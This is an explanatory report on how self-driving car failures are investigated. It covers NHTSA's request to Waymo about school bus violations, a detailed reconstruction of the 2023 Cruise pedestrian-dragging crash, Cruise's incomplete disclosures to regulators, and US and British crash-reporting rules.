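The NTSB can't employ specialists in every company's software, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as parties. Parties provide engineers and data and may propose findings, but they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The NTSB alone decides the probable cause. The parties to its open investigation of the Austin school bus violations are Waymo and the school district. The district's bus cameras give investigators video that doesn't come from Waymo.

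Investigators almost always have to rely on the developer. A log of detections and planned paths is hard to interpret without the program that displays it, and often only the developer has that program. In the Tempe investigation, the two simulations of the crash came from Volvo and Uber, which both had an interest in the results. Even honest engineers choose which data to display and which reruns to try, and investigators can't ask for a view they don't know exists. They can reduce this problem by keeping an unaltered copy of the raw data, comparing the developer's display with outside video, and choosing some of the reruns themselves.

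The NTSB can remove a party that breaks its rules from an investigation. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had published information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had decided to withdraw. After removing a developer, investigators may still need its help to decode the data.

US law bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, although they can use its factual findings. This may make engineers more willing to speak openly, but it also means a jury may never hear the most independent explanation of a crash.

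### What NHTSA asked Waymo to explain

The information request that NHTSA sent Waymo on 3 December 2025 is close to a specification for explaining a driving failure. It contains 12 numbered requests, and a late or incomplete answer can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million. The table matches the main technical requests with the methods described earlier.

| What NHTSA asked for | What can supply it | What may still be missing |
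|---|---|---|
| Video from 30 seconds before a possible violation until 30 seconds after it | Saved camera data | The car may have overwritten the images if it hit nothing |
| Video of any remote assistance | The company's server records | What the agent could see when answering |
| Video synchronised with planned paths, other road users' predicted movements, speeds and acceleration | Logs from each stage of the software | An end-to-end model may make no separate predictions |
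| A brief account of the decision-making | A comparison of each stage with the street, followed by counterfactual replay | Proof that the account is faithful, if nobody reran the event |
| More perception and planning views where the behaviour is "not fully interpretable" | Saved detections, including low-scoring ones, and tracks | Whether the car acted on what the views show |
| Causes, failure mechanisms and failure modes | Replay, design documents and similar cases from the fleet | Why a trained network came to behave as it did |

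NHTSA doesn't define the terms in the last row. Engineers generally use "failure mode" for the way a system fails, "failure mechanism" for the process that produces the failure, and "cause" for what starts that process. In Waymo's account of the school bus recall, the mode was driving on past a stopped bus, the mechanism was a calculation that the car was in the bus's way, and the cause was a new prediction method that disrupted an older feature. A company that reports only the mode hasn't explained why the violation happened.

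NHTSA's request for further views asks Waymo to show the elements that "influenced" the decision, but a picture of what the software calculated can't show which elements did. Like NHTSA's letter to Tesla, the request covers only tests and simulations that the company has done or planned. For each element that Waymo names, NHTSA could also ask the company to rerun the software with that element changed and report whether the car still drives on. A heat map would be an even weaker answer, unless Waymo had shown that its heat-map method could reveal a known fault in the same network.

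For crashes, NHTSA wants video that continues until the car comes to its final stop. It defines a crash event to include whatever the car does after the collision. Two years earlier, Cruise had left its regulators badly informed about what its car did after a collision.

### What Cruise's car perceived

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

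Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reviews, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. The table combines Exponent's timings with speeds that Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, read from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
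|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, with the taxi 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The taxi starts moving again | up to 7.7 mph |
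| +8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

The taxi's software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly until the Nissan hit her. About two seconds before that collision, its predicted paths for the two met. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the taxi's own path, so it did not respond.

After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. It braked because something was occupying the road ahead, and Cruise had designed it to treat unidentified objects as possible people. A steadier "pedestrian" label would therefore not have changed how it classed her when it chose its response to the impact, a choice that depended on her position.

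Exponent's conclusion about the first impact doesn't fit its own calculation. It wrote that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even by reacting to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the taxi's impact. Yet it calculated that a brake command as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact completely. That left the taxi about two seconds to react to the Nissan's collision. Cruise went further in its summary, writing that the taxi "unavoidably struck her".

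Exponent also compared the taxi with a human driver. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, at least 3.1 seconds in total, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. That may be right for a driver already traveling at 17.6 mph, but the result depends on the starting speed, as it did in Waymo's Santa Monica comparison.

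Koopman points out that the taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. He argues that this may have broken a California law requiring drivers to slow down or take other precautions for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Judging by the recorded speeds, the taxi could probably have stopped in time if it had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane. It would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, twice the real distance, and would have needed less than 10 metres to stop, even with the same half-second delay before braking.

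Koopman also criticises Exponent for changing its standard of comparison. The taxi seems highly capable when it accelerates based on a prediction, but Exponent compares it with an ordinary human when it brakes late. An investigator can avoid this by choosing the standard before looking at the result.

### Why it moved again

The taxi's collision software used the last tracked position of an object to determine which side of the car had hit it. Just before impact, the taxi's body blocked the relevant lidars from detecting any of the woman except her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the taxi and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

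The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. The taxi moved forward with the woman underneath. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them. The taxi stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. Without the slip, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

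Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by its own account, correcting either error would apparently have kept the taxi still. This resembles the earlier example in which both the camera and the map had to fail. Nothing in the sequence of events makes one error more responsible than the other, and ranking them could lead a reader to conclude that the map needed less attention.

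Neither error explains why Cruise let a taxi move without asking anyone after it hit what might be a person. The taxi contacted a remote assistance centre in Arizona, but it started moving 0.05 seconds after it stopped, before a person could have answered. Koopman considers a short wait for human confirmation the obvious safeguard. He suspects that Cruise preferred to clear the lane because the city had complained for months about its taxis blocking traffic, though the published reviews don't confirm this. Exponent and Quinn Emanuel did not review Cruise's wider safety practices, so neither examined who had approved the design or what risks the approvers had considered.

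Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds the decision to operate without a safety driver. A safety driver would probably have felt the impact and kept the taxi stopped. These decisions are organisational causes of the dragging and should be kept separate from Cruise's later mistakes in reporting it.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. According to notes of later interviews, one remote operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the taxi pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Cruise still rated the collision as minor for the first two hours, and Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive proof that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night. Koopman attributes this to poor communication between the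 contractors and Cruise's crisis team. He also notes that neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have called the emergency services, and that the services relied on a bystander's call.

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager told colleagues in an internal message that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew before the company began briefing officials later that morning. Cruise planned to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and what each audience learned differed:

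- **NHTSA:** the internet connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the impact and never restarted it. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon.
- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV):** officials said the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered showing all of it, and an examination of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the matter.
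- **City police, fire and transport officials:** they saw the full video and discussed the dragging.
- **Journalists:** they saw a version that ended before the dragging, and Cruise didn't correct its public account after learning more.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. The instructions called for details from before, during and after the crash, but some Cruise employees thought they had to describe only the collision. A paralegal drafted the first report, which Cruise filed almost 11 hours after the internal message. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that it had nothing to update. It included the dragging in its 30-day report on 3 November, after its owner, General Motors, pressed for a full account.

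By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise was recalling 950 vehicles to change the collision software. The woman reportedly settled for $8 million to $12 million, so no court ruled on the cause of her injuries.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. But in November 2024, in a case brought by federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

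That outcome supports Koopman's warning that readers should expect a review paid for by the company to resolve doubts in the company's favour. Quinn Emanuel hadn't interviewed the regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school centre that studies technology, noted that Exponent was known for working with defendants. The reviews can still be useful. Exponent's finding that the taxi could have braked in time is especially credible because it went against its client's interest.

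### The duty to report crashes

Cruise filed those reports under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the current order, which applies if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
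|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck, or an airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| No such harm, but a vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Certain other crashes with property damage | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The monthly reports cover crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and crashes where the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something. Before the 2025 changes, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to file an update. Now they must update a report within a month if they learn something materially new about certain items, including the description of what happened.

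NHTSA argues that the longer deadline reduces work without weakening investigations, because its staff often took several days to follow up anyway. The Cruise case supports this, since Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed an incomplete report on the first day. Removing the tow-away rule for driver assistance is harder to defend. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the change and called for more reporting. A car that misses a stop sign and hits a wall may need a tow truck even if nobody goes to hospital, and without a report NHTSA could lose an early warning.

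The order has a larger gap for anyone studying missed signs, because it covers only crashes. Companies don't have to report a driverless taxi that runs a stop sign or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta violation from the media. In 2026 it asked for a three-year extension of its authority to collect the crash reports, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* defended mandatory reporting as essential to oversight.

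### Britain's planned inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their job, much like that of Britain's air, rail and sea accident investigators, will be to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They have not started work, and the rest of the Act is not due to take effect until late 2027.

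Inspectors of this kind could have asked Cruise why its design let a taxi move after hitting something that might have been a person, even if every engineer had followed the company's rules. They could also study a missed stop sign that injured nobody and gave nobody a reason to sue. Engineers should be more open when an inquiry doesn't assign blame, but companies will still have some reason to be cautious, because the police and the courts may want the same evidence.

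### What the public can check

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, but they must justify the request, mark the material and supply a redacted copy for the public. The redactions can remove the answer outsiders most need. For example, Waymo's reply about school zones appeared blank in the public copy.

Exponent's review of the Cruise collision has a similar problem. The published version includes the timeline and conclusions, but most of two technical sections is blacked out, including their headings. Those sections cover the moments around the impact and the taxi's response afterwards. Readers can check whether the taxi had time to brake, but they can't find out why the tracker got the woman's location wrong or how the software ranked different collisions. Koopman had to assume that the hidden pages didn't contradict the visible ones.

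Companies may withhold such details to protect trade secrets or because they fear that attackers would exploit a published weakness. These reasons are less convincing for a rule that the company has already replaced. Cruise had updated its collision software by the time it released the review, so publishing the old rule would have revealed little about the cars it hoped to run next. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published each label that Uber's software had given the pedestrian and the rules for predicting her path, so outsiders could examine the explanation without the source code.

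The company could reasonably publish the synchronised video with faces obscured, the relevant detections and tracks, the software version and the results of any reruns. Investigators could examine the source code and trained networks in private, then state publicly whether the unpublished evidence supports the company's account. The company would keep its most valuable secrets, and outsiders could still find contradictions like the one in Exponent's review.

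The United States has no general requirement of this kind. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later it began work on new guidance covering remote assistance and what cars should do after a crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) also reports that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for national data-sharing initiatives. Sharing crash data would not necessarily give the public the evidence behind a company's explanation.
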